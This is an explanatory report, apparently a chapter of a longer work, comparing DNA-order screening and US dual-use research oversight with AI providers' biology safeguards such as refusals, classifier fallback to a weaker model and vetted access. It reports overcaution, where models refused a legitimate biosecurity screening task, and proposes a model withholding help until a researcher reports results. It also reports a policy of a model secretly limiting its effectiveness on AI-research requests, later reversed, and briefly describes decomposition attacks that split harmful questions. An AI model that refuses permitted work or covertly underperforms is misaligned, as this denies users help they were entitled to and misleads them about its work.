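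## How do DNA suppliers handle orders they cannot classify?

A company that makes DNA can usually hold a worrying customer's order and ask what it is for, instead of banning the customer or doing nothing. Suppliers have worked this way for more than fifteen years, so their experience is a useful precedent for AI companies.

DNA suppliers make nucleic acids (DNA and a related molecule, RNA) to order. The customer sends a sequence, a string of letters that stand for the molecule's chemical units, or nucleotides, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) lists vaccines, diagnostic tests, medicines, agriculture and industrial biotechnology among the fields that depend on such orders. Some laboratories instead buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA on site.

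A DNA order can be dangerous because a virus is little more than genes in a wrapper. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) point out that synthetic nucleic acids are unique among laboratory supplies because someone could use them to create a pathogen without a live sample. Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer showed this in 2002 by making infectious poliovirus. The great majority of orders are for beneficial work, but some of that work requires sequences from dangerous pathogens.

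### From order to shipment

A supplier verifies a customer's identity and basic legitimacy when the customer opens an account, and checks the shipping and payment details when an order arrives, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Software also compares the ordered sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

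For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 suppliers and related organizations in late 2023 about how they screen orders. Most of the companies drew their sequences of concern from government lists, such as the export control lists of the Australia Group and the European Union. Many used BLAST, a free program that finds the known sequences most similar to a new one. If the closest match was a sequence of concern, the software flagged the order and a person reviewed it.

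A flag often means only that the order needs an export or import license. In other cases, the company asks the customer to show a legitimate use for the sequence and adequate safety procedures for handling it, then fills or cancels the order. It can also report the customer to the authorities, but the companies that had done so had done it only once or twice.

Kane and Parker interviewed 18 of the 56 organizations they approached. Most of the 18 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association whose members agree to screen orders. Companies with poor procedures had reason to decline, so practice across the industry is probably less careful than the interviews suggest.

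### When the match is ambiguous

Suppose the virologist orders the gene for a surface protein of a bird flu virus. The software identifies the gene correctly, but the supplier still has to decide whether to send it, because a vaccine developer might order the same gene.

The supplier's reviewer therefore looks for evidence about her. Acelas and colleagues divide the search into five tasks:

1. Confirm that she works where she says she does.
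2. Confirm that the institution does life science research.
3. Confirm that her email address belongs to the institution.
4. Check whether she or the institution appears on a sanctions or export control list.
5. Look for publications, patents or other work related to the sequence.

If the public record is not enough, the reviewer can ask the customer for documents such as a grant award or an approval from a biosafety committee, which reviews the safety of an institution's experiments. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* describes US guidance recommending that customers declare sequences of concern and send proof of legitimacy when they place an order, rather than waiting to be asked.

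Her anonymous email address would count against her here, as it did with the AI provider. But reviewers don't apply this rule consistently. When Acelas and colleagues had AI models carry out the checks, the models missed a warranted flag in 15.0% of the email checks on customers in China, often because the customer was an otherwise reputable researcher with a personal address. The study counts these as errors, although a supplier might reasonably decide that a good publication record outweighs a personal address.

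None of the companies that Kane and Parker interviewed gave any person or institution general permission to order sequences of concern. One company skipped the follow-up when a customer reordered a sequence it had already cleared, but it did a new review when the customer ordered a different sequence of concern.

### What a review costs

In the trial by Acelas and colleagues, two of the coauthors searched the public record on each customer and decided whether to fill the order, refuse it or ask for more information. This took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, which costs $14.04 at the wages suppliers advertise. The time and cost do not include writing to the customer or checking the documents that come back, and how long that takes depends partly on how quickly the customer answers.

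In the United Kingdom, a legitimacy check costs an estimated £73 for each order that the software flags, or £0.95 per order when spread over all gene-length orders, compared with £0.10 for checking the sequence. Acelas and colleagues cite these estimates from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many people who commented on the US guidance said that manual review of false positives was the greatest cost of screening.

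The British figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of orders suspicious enough to need a review. If the whole £0.95 went to reviewing flagged orders, the share would be 0.95 ÷ 73, or about 1.3%. It would be lower if some of the money went to routine checks on every customer. A reviewer can spend an hour on one order when 99 others need no attention, but the expense still puts suppliers that check orders at a disadvantage against those that do not.

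AI could reduce the cost of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues gave five models the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to scientific and sanctions databases, correctly decided whether to raise a flag 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the two human screeners. Screening with the model cost $1.18 and took 2.5 minutes per customer, including a person's review of its findings. The human screeners knew the field but were not professional reviewers, and every profile belonged to someone with a public record, so a student or a technician would be harder to check. Acelas and colleagues recommend that people keep the final decision.

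The researchers had to leave out several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models frequently refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns. Their safeguards blocked the task even though it was part of work on a defense against biological attacks.

### Why a sequence does not reveal its function

Screening software mainly measures how closely sequences resemble each other, which is an imperfect guide to what they do. A dangerous bacterium shares many genes with harmless relatives because both have to feed and divide, so a match to the dangerous species may be to an ordinary gene. Conversely, proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes, and a protein's function depends largely on its shape. A gene's effect also depends on the organism that carries it and the other genes present.

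Short sequences are particularly ambiguous because they are more likely to match genes in many organisms. The usual minimum length for screening has been falling from 200 nucleotides to 50. Screening shorter sequences catches more dangerous ones but, as Kane and Parker note, also produces more false positives.

Experts have also disagreed about what counts as a sequence of concern. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a comparison of four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including many from uncontrolled relatives of controlled pathogens. The systems agreed on just over 80% of the sequences. Results look much better in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which sent developers a set of sequences without the answers. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more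 than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly.

These results are closer than they seem. If four tools were each right 95% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, all four would agree on only about 81% of sequences. In the NIST test, the tools disagreed largely because their developers defined a sequence of concern differently or designed their software differently. Better software cannot settle a difference of definition, so the four-system comparison led to a review in which scientists and other interested parties wrote common criteria. The US health department had already recommended a broader definition, under which screening would eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism (HHS, 2023). This definition describes the danger better, but applying it requires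 first finding out what each sequence does.

AI makes resemblance a weaker guide because design programs can propose proteins that differ from any in nature but may still do the same job as a natural one. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, including developers of screening software, used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the resulting sequences through four screening tools, which did not detect them reliably. After developers corrected the software, the tools caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so whether those versions would work is only a prediction.

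Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a harder test in which four corrected tools were given only short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two reliably recognized pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Suppliers therefore have effective defenses against the redesigns tested so far. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods because the design programs keep improving.

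### The rules in December 2026

The United States makes screening a condition of research funding, the United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance, and the European Union has proposed a law that would bind suppliers directly. Export controls and sanctions apply separately.

The American requirements began with a framework that the White House published in April 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers could choose their own screening software and attested to their own compliance. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework.

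The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. After a violation, a researcher can immediately lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

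The policy takes effect in phases, and much of it is not yet in force as of December 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time.

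The policy does not cover companies and individuals without federal research money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the wider market, but neither is law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking for such legislation. It would help careful manufacturers because their competitors would have to pay for screening too. It would also give AI companies a second chance to stop someone their own monitors had missed, at least if that person needed to order DNA. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report might not have needed to, since the group probably had the viruses already.

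The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need. The act was still a draft in July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers.

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what DSIT, the British government's science department, expects of anyone who makes, uses or passes on synthetic nucleic acids in the country. The guidance is not legally binding.

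*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may still adopt American rules to keep access to the US market. Companies with few American customers have less reason to do so. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit requirement to screen.

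### What AI companies can borrow

Asking the customer is the part of this system that AI companies could copy most easily. Acelas and colleagues suggest using similar checks to decide who gets access to AI models with biological capabilities. Checking the roughly 10,000 flagged users in the earlier invented example would cost about $12,000 with AI assistance, or $140,000 by hand, so money would not be much of an obstacle. But a DNA supplier starts with a name, an institution and a shipping address, while the virologist's AI provider has only an anonymous email address. The provider would have to ask her for these details before checking them, and if the account belonged to a reseller, the answers might describe the wrong person.

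Suppliers also approve a particular sequence for a particular customer. An AI provider could approve the virologist for one project without agreeing to answer every question about dangerous viruses. It would then need to recognize when she had moved on to something else. This is easier for DNA suppliers because they can see when an order contains a different sequence.

A supplier can see the whole sequence, even if its function is uncertain, so two reviewers who disagree are still judging the same thing. A conversation with an AI model may not show the user's whole plan. The virologist can ask for a summary, then an opinion, then help with a table, without revealing the most important part of hers. The closest equivalent to a DNA order is a genetic sequence written by the model, which the provider could check with the same software a supplier uses.

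Timing is a harder difference to overcome. DNA customers already have to wait while the supplier makes and ships their order, so they don't notice a 15-minute review, and if the supplier refuses the order, the DNA never ships. An AI model answers within seconds. The provider could hold certain answers for human review, but a scientist who had to wait a day for each reply would soon switch to another model. If the provider reviews the account afterward instead, the customer already has whatever help the model gave.

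Suppliers can also examine an old order if a new one raises doubts. All but one of those Kane and Parker interviewed kept their records for at least eight years, whereas some AI customers pay for a service that keeps none. Suppliers usually promise not to share a customer's sequences with outsiders, since these can be valuable trade secrets, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. They protect confidentiality by limiting who sees the records they keep.

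Even a thorough supplier checks only whether the virologist has a legitimate need for a gene, which is a narrower question than the one the AI provider faces. A real post, a grant and a biosafety approval are good evidence of that need. They are much weaker evidence that her experiment is safe, and they would not expose a state weapons program with real laboratories and qualified staff. The supplier relies on the biosafety committee to judge the experiment itself. An AI provider could ask her for the same approval, but it would be only as reliable as the committee's judgment.

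## How do research overseers judge an experiment before its results are known?

Since 2012, US policy has had reviewers judge research by what it can be "reasonably anticipated" to produce. If a dangerous result is likely enough, they look more closely at the work. They do not have to prove that it is dangerous or that the scientist means harm.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied this test to 15 pathogens and toxins but did not explain how likely a result had to be. Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), a result counts only if scientists with relevant expertise expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Results they consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count, though they need not be confident that a result will happen.

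### Who decides, and on what conditions

The 2024 policy divided the research it covered into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Listed dangerous pathogens and toxins | Pathogens likely to be capable of causing a pandemic, or that the work could make so |
| Anticipated results | Any of nine, such as easier spread, a changed range of hosts or resistance to treatment | Any of four, such as easier spread among humans or the re-creation of an extinct pathogen |
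| Who decides on funding | A senior official at the funding agency | A higher-ranking official, after a review by the agency's parent department |
| Progress reports | Yearly | Twice a year |

Category 1 research also had to be open to seriously harmful misuse with little or no modification. If the hypothetical virologist works with highly pathogenic bird flu, her experiments on how it adapts to mammals would probably be in Category 1, because she expects to change which hosts it can infect. If experts also expected the virus to spread more easily among people, the work would move to Category 2.

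Under this policy, she would make the initial assessment herself and declare it in her grant application. If the agency was considering funding her, a committee of at least five people at her institution would check her assessment, and any member involved in the project would have to recuse themselves. She and the committee would then write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments in question could not begin until the agency had approved the plan and decided that the benefits justified the risks. For Category 2, the department's reviewers also had to find that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

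A plan might change the design of an experiment, add security measures, require a test of whether existing drugs worked against the altered virus, or settle how the scientists would publish their findings. The committee had to review the plan at least once a year, and the institution had to keep track of the resulting organisms and destroy them when it no longer needed them. If an experiment outside the two categories began to look as though it belonged in one, the scientist had to stop and report it. Overseers could therefore approve work they were unsure about and still limit its possible consequences.

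### The bird flu papers

The 2012 policy came out during a dispute over experiments that were already finished. In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper about a virus with bird flu genes that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Before publication, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers.

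In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. It wanted the full versions to go to scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them. Board members said the possible harm was unusually large, although they could not say how likely it was. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments while the debate continued.

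The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012, after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

The board changed its advice partly because the danger looked smaller. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, whereas early accounts had suggested a virus that was both contagious and deadly. The board also concluded that neither paper would immediately enable misuse. It gave more weight to the benefits as well, because knowing which mutations mattered might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in the field. The advice also changed because nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to vetted readers, as the board had preferred. The realistic choice was therefore between publishing everything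 and withholding it from nearly everyone.

The board knew much more than an overseer usually does, because the experiments were over and it could read the results. Even so, a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed with the majority. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterward that officials had arranged the March meeting to favor publication. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since, but misuse was unlikely anyway, so this is weak evidence that the board was right to change its mind.

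The review also came after the viruses had been made, so it could affect only who could read about them. The 2012 policy, issued the same week as the board's second vote, therefore moved review to the start of a project. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the later American rules on enhanced pathogens to these two papers.

### What applies in December 2026

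The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH then suspended projects that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

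The US government's new policy is stricter. It prohibits federal funding for any research that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven results. These include helping a pathogen spread, evade a vaccine or infect new hosts. Research that "could potentially" have such a result can still be funded, but only if a single independent body first reviews it and recommends funding. The policy also covers harmful biological agents in general, whereas Category 1 relied on a list of agents.

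The new policy keeps the 2024 definition almost word for word but now explains the phrase "has the potential". It does not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially", the phrases that determine which work the government bans and which it reviews. A cautious university could take "could potentially" to include results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. The earlier test excluded such results.

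The plan's purpose has also changed. In 2024 it described how to do risky work safely, but now it must ensure that the prohibited research does not happen, for example by altering the experiment. A project that might produce a virus able to infect new hosts could once have gone ahead with extra precautions, but under the new policy the scientist must either redesign it until that risk is no longer substantial or find funding elsewhere.

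Much of this system is still missing. The policy gave federal agencies 90 days from its issue (until October 18) to set up the review body and 120 days (until November 17) to publish guidance, though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), said that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, showed no NIH guidance on the policy in late November, and the projects NIH had flagged were still paused. As of early December 2026, the funding ban is official policy, but a scientist with a paused NIH project apparently has no working procedure for getting it cleared.

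The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make what the computer designed, so a scientist can do a lot of planning with an AI model before any overseer has to review the project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor the use of AI in biology instead of prohibiting funding for it.

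### How well does the test work?

The published evidence consists mostly of audits and individual cases, which do not give an error rate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the health department's rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). It found that the department had no standard for interpreting the phrase "reasonably anticipated", so officials could read it differently and miss research that needed review. Only three projects had gone through the department's review since 2017, and the office could not tell whether this was because such research was rare or because scientists and officials were overlooking it.

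The 2024 definition was only a partial answer, because people attach very different probabilities to phrases like "non-trivial likelihood." Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His colleagues had agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an invasion of Yugoslavia, but when he asked what odds each of them had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Virologists who agree that a result has a non-trivial likelihood may disagree just as widely about how probable it is. This matters more if the consequence is a ban than if it is only a review, since a reviewer will look at the details.

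The test also depends on scientists to report their own work. EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH decided that the project did not need the department's special review, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to do this after mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. (NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.) EcoHealth disputed that the result had met the condition for reporting, and said it had described the experiment in a 2018 progress report.

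The 2026 policy is meant to make reporting more reliable. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Someone whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognize and report such a result can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility, even if the failure was an honest mistake. This penalty gives scientists a strong reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid the subject.

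Critics have faulted the rules both for being too loose and for being too strict. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* found substantial gaps in the policies that preceded the 2024 one. When the government widened the rules in 2024, COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the new policy "vastly expands" what institutions must review. A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), describes similar complaints about the 2026 policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks that policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

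The paused projects support the criticism that the pause was too broad. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list.

Defenders of broad rules can answer that a review is not a ban, and that under the 2024 policy committees could still find covered research worth doing. That is a good answer when reviews are quick and usually end in conditions the scientist can meet, but it is much less persuasive to someone whose tuberculosis project has been on hold since 2025.

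### Could an AI company use the same test?

An overseer has the virologist's full protocol, knows where she works and can ask her committee to inspect the laboratory, while an AI company has her messages and a contract that lets it limit or end her access but not change how she runs an experiment. But overseers learn about dangerous work mainly because scientists declare it, and they have little power over laboratories that receive no federal money. An AI company may come across undeclared work, including work with private or foreign funding.

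The test would still be useful to an AI company because it is about an experiment's consequences, which a reviewer can partly judge from a description of the work. The company could ask what the virologist's work could reasonably be expected to produce without first deciding whether she was lying about her motives. It could also take its list of worrying results from public policy, so customers would know in advance what would lead to questions. Anthropic had seen enough of its bird flu researcher's plan to make this kind of judgment, and it described the pathogen in the 2024 policy's terms.

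With most customers, the company would also be uncertain which experiment they were planning. Suppose experts think a certain experiment has a 20% chance of producing a virus that infects mammals more easily. An overseer reading a proposal for it can assume that the scientist intends to do it. An AI company that has seen only a few of her questions might think there is a 30% chance that she is planning that experiment and not a safer one. The chance of the dangerous result is then 6%, assuming she carries out her plan. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether 6% is non-trivial, and the company's 30% is a guess.

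Research overseers also have no reason to ask about uplift, since a dangerous experiment concerns them no matter who helped plan it. An AI company would need to add a condition about uplift to the test. It could, for example, require that experts who saw what the company had seen would expect, with a non-trivial likelihood, both that the work would produce a listed result and that the model's help would materially advance it. This would exclude the virologist's request to tighten a grant application but might include her request for help planning animal experiments.

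The company would also choose its own experts and judge its own paying customers. Under the 2024 policy, officials could not review a Category 2 project if they reported directly to the head of the office funding it. The 2026 policy gives the review to a single outside body. An AI company could appoint outside virologists to decide doubtful cases, or at least to check a sample of its decisions.

Even with these changes, "reasonably anticipated" is too weak a standard for closing an account, because much honest research on dangerous viruses would meet it. It works better for deciding when to ask a customer for the protocol or for evidence that a committee has approved the work. In the invented figures used earlier, a 1% chance that the help was sufficiently dangerous justified asking for verification but not a ban, and a 1% chance could easily count as non-trivial.

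The rule about stopping when an experiment produces an unexpected result may be even more useful to an AI company. Scientists often ask a model to interpret surprising data, so an alarming result may reach the model before it reaches any committee. If the virologist's virus unexpectedly began to spread between animals, the model could decline to help plan the next experiment until she had reported the result to her institution.

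## Which responses are available, and what does each achieve?

A provider with doubts about the virologist has many options between ignoring her and closing her account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn people it suspects of breaking its rules, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. A provider can also change individual answers without restricting the account. The table lists eight responses, roughly in order of how much they burden an honest customer.

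| Response | Evidence it needs | What it prevents | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less specific answer | A sensitive topic | Easy access to the details | Yes, by giving a fuller answer later |
| Closer monitoring | One serious flag or several minor ones | Nothing directly, but the provider can act sooner | Mostly, although reviewers may have read private work |
| A question about purpose | A request the customer has not explained | Little at first | Yes |
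| A switch to a weaker model | A topic on which the stronger model could add danger | The extra help the stronger model would have given | Yes, from one question to the next |
| An identity or institutional check | A request for restricted help, or doubts about who is asking | Access by impostors and by people who insist on anonymity | Yes, but the provider now knows who the customer is |
| Refusal | A request whose answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands | That answer from that model | Yes |
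| Suspension | Signs serious enough for an urgent review | All further help during the review | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Ban | A proven violation or strong evidence of danger | Further help through that account | Yes, if the provider reconsiders |

All eight are easier to undo than a dangerous answer, which the customer keeps.

### Vague answers, questions and refusals

The model can give a less specific answer that explains general principles but leaves out quantities and steps. The provider then has to decide whether to tell the customer that the answer is limited. Anthropic faced this choice in another field. Its safety document for Fable 5 said the model would recognize requests about developing advanced language models and limit its own effectiveness without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using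 Claude*, reports that the company apologized after an outcry and made the limits visible.

The one advantage of secretly weakening an answer is that an attacker who doesn't know it is incomplete has no reason to look for the rest. But the virologist might mistake the weakened answer for the model's best and design an experiment around it. A badly designed experiment with a dangerous virus can hurt people, so in biology the provider should say when it is holding something back.

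Closer monitoring can stop a dangerous answer only if it happens before the customer sees the answer. Wybitul suggests that when a classifier is unsure about an answer, the system could log more of the conversation and put the answer through another safety review before showing it to the customer. The customer would wait a little longer and might not know why.

Asking customers about their purpose can help even if they lie, because a lie commits them to a story that the provider can compare with their later requests. It can also give the provider a reason to act that it can prove. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization that gives false or misleading information in its application, or fails to report a change, is in material breach of its contract. OpenAI could therefore end its access without proving that the biology was dangerous. Anthropic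 has used its regional rule in a similar way, but OpenAI's terms work in every country and are more closely related to the worry about dangerous use. Honest projects also change direction, so a mismatch between the stated purpose and later requests is usually a reason to ask again.

Refusal needs less evidence than any action against an account, because the provider does not have to believe anything bad about the customer. Anthropic says in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". But a refusal stops only one answer, and the customer can reword the question or ask a different model. Suspension stops all use of the account at once, and without an end date it is effectively a ban, so it is most useful when the provider can finish its review quickly.

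### The switch to a weaker model

A provider can also have a less capable model answer the customer. Anthropic has done this with Fable 5 since releasing it in June 2026. When a classifier detects restricted biology, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That would have delayed access for programmers and everyone else who had no interest in viruses.

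The original classifier had a wide safety margin, so it caught many requests that were very likely harmless. To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the change had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

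Most of the benefit goes to doctors, nurses and people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the virologist would probably notice little difference. Anthropic acknowledges that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The 85% drop in fallbacks shows how broad the first filter was. If the retrained classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can safely answer. But the drop does not measure how many dangerous requests get through, because a less sensitive classifier would also reduce fallbacks.

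Falling back to a weaker model withholds only the extra help the stronger model could have given. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. If that customer had started with Fable 5 and the classifier had switched them to Opus 5, they would have received the same very useful help. The bird flu researcher could use only models from Anthropic's weakest class, which limited the help much more. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, so it does not answer every request it receives.

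A fallback to a weaker model is much better for an honest scientist than a refusal, and it gives her less reason to leave. It also requires no judgment about her, which is its main weakness too, because a vaccine developer with an impeccable record gets the same weaker model as an anonymous stranger unless the provider has some way to tell them apart.

### Programs for vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that give more help to customers they have checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research lets organizations use its main models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Applicants must provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they have authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval.

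The form also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who watches for those threats and oversees the program. The controls might include background checks and periodic reviews of who has access. A customer that suspects misuse must notify OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

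Approved customers still face limits. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the models may give selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons. OpenAI also continues to monitor these institutions for abuse.

For the most advanced work, OpenAI has a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes who can apply to use it. Selected agencies of the US government and its allies can apply if they have an approved public health or biodefense mission. Developers of defensive tools in any country can apply for sponsored access, and OpenAI invites universities, nonprofits and companies whose projects have a clear public benefit. One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that screens DNA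 orders by what the sequences do, which would address the main weakness of screening by resemblance.

The virologist could argue that her work belongs in this program because it has defensive uses. OpenAI would then have to decide whether her project was defensive. Vetting gives the company more information, including her name, institution and stated plan, but the research remains dual use.

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest Mythos model, the company's most capable for biology research, as available to vetted organizations. Anthropic's usage policy and the monitoring that enforces it apply to everyone who uses its models.

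Continued monitoring is important because vetted customers may be more dangerous, on average, than the general public. Suppose that all 10 dangerous people among the million biology users in the earlier example apply for vetted access, along with 20,000 honest scientists, and that vetting rejects nine of the ten and admits every honest applicant. About 1 in 20,000 vetted users is then dangerous, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all biology users, because dangerous people had more reason to apply. The one who was admitted also has access to better help than before. Fewer dangerous people would apply if they expected the check to expose them, but a provider that relaxed its monitoring after approval would be relying on this deterrent effect.

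### Access by category of content

Wybitul's 2025 proposal would make vetting more precise by basing the proof a user must provide on the kind of content requested. A provider would work with specialists to divide a field into categories by risk. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

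The specialists would have to divide the field into small parts. Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, while users might ask a model separately how to obtain a pathogen, grow it, purify it or operate the equipment. For each part, the specialists would judge how often people use it for harmless and for harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this can work, since its lists include both controlled chemicals and their ingredients. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that legitimate scientists also need.

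When the model produced an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user had the right credential. If the user lacked it and the classification was clear, the system would refuse and tell the user which credential was missing. An ordinary identity check costs less than $2 per person, and the provider would need to check each person only once.

Classifiers of the kind companies already use could do this. Wybitul also suggests a more speculative design in which a model stores its knowledge of each restricted category in a separate module. Answering a virology question would activate the virology module, and the system would then check the user's credentials. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this design when he proposed it.

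Refusing by default makes decomposition attacks harder. In these attacks, a user splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. Current systems may refuse the harmful question but answer every part. Under Wybitul's scheme, systems would also refuse to answer the sensitive parts for anyone without credentials.

Wybitul argues that credentials can benefit everyone if providers ask for them only where they would otherwise refuse, since an honest user who declines to be verified is no worse off. That is true for users, but safety suffers if even a few dangerous people pass the check, because they then get answers the provider used to refuse them. He proposes making the check strict enough to deter nearly all of them. A stricter check also excludes more honest people, so the provider still faces a trade-off, though it should be a better one.

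### Know Your Scientist

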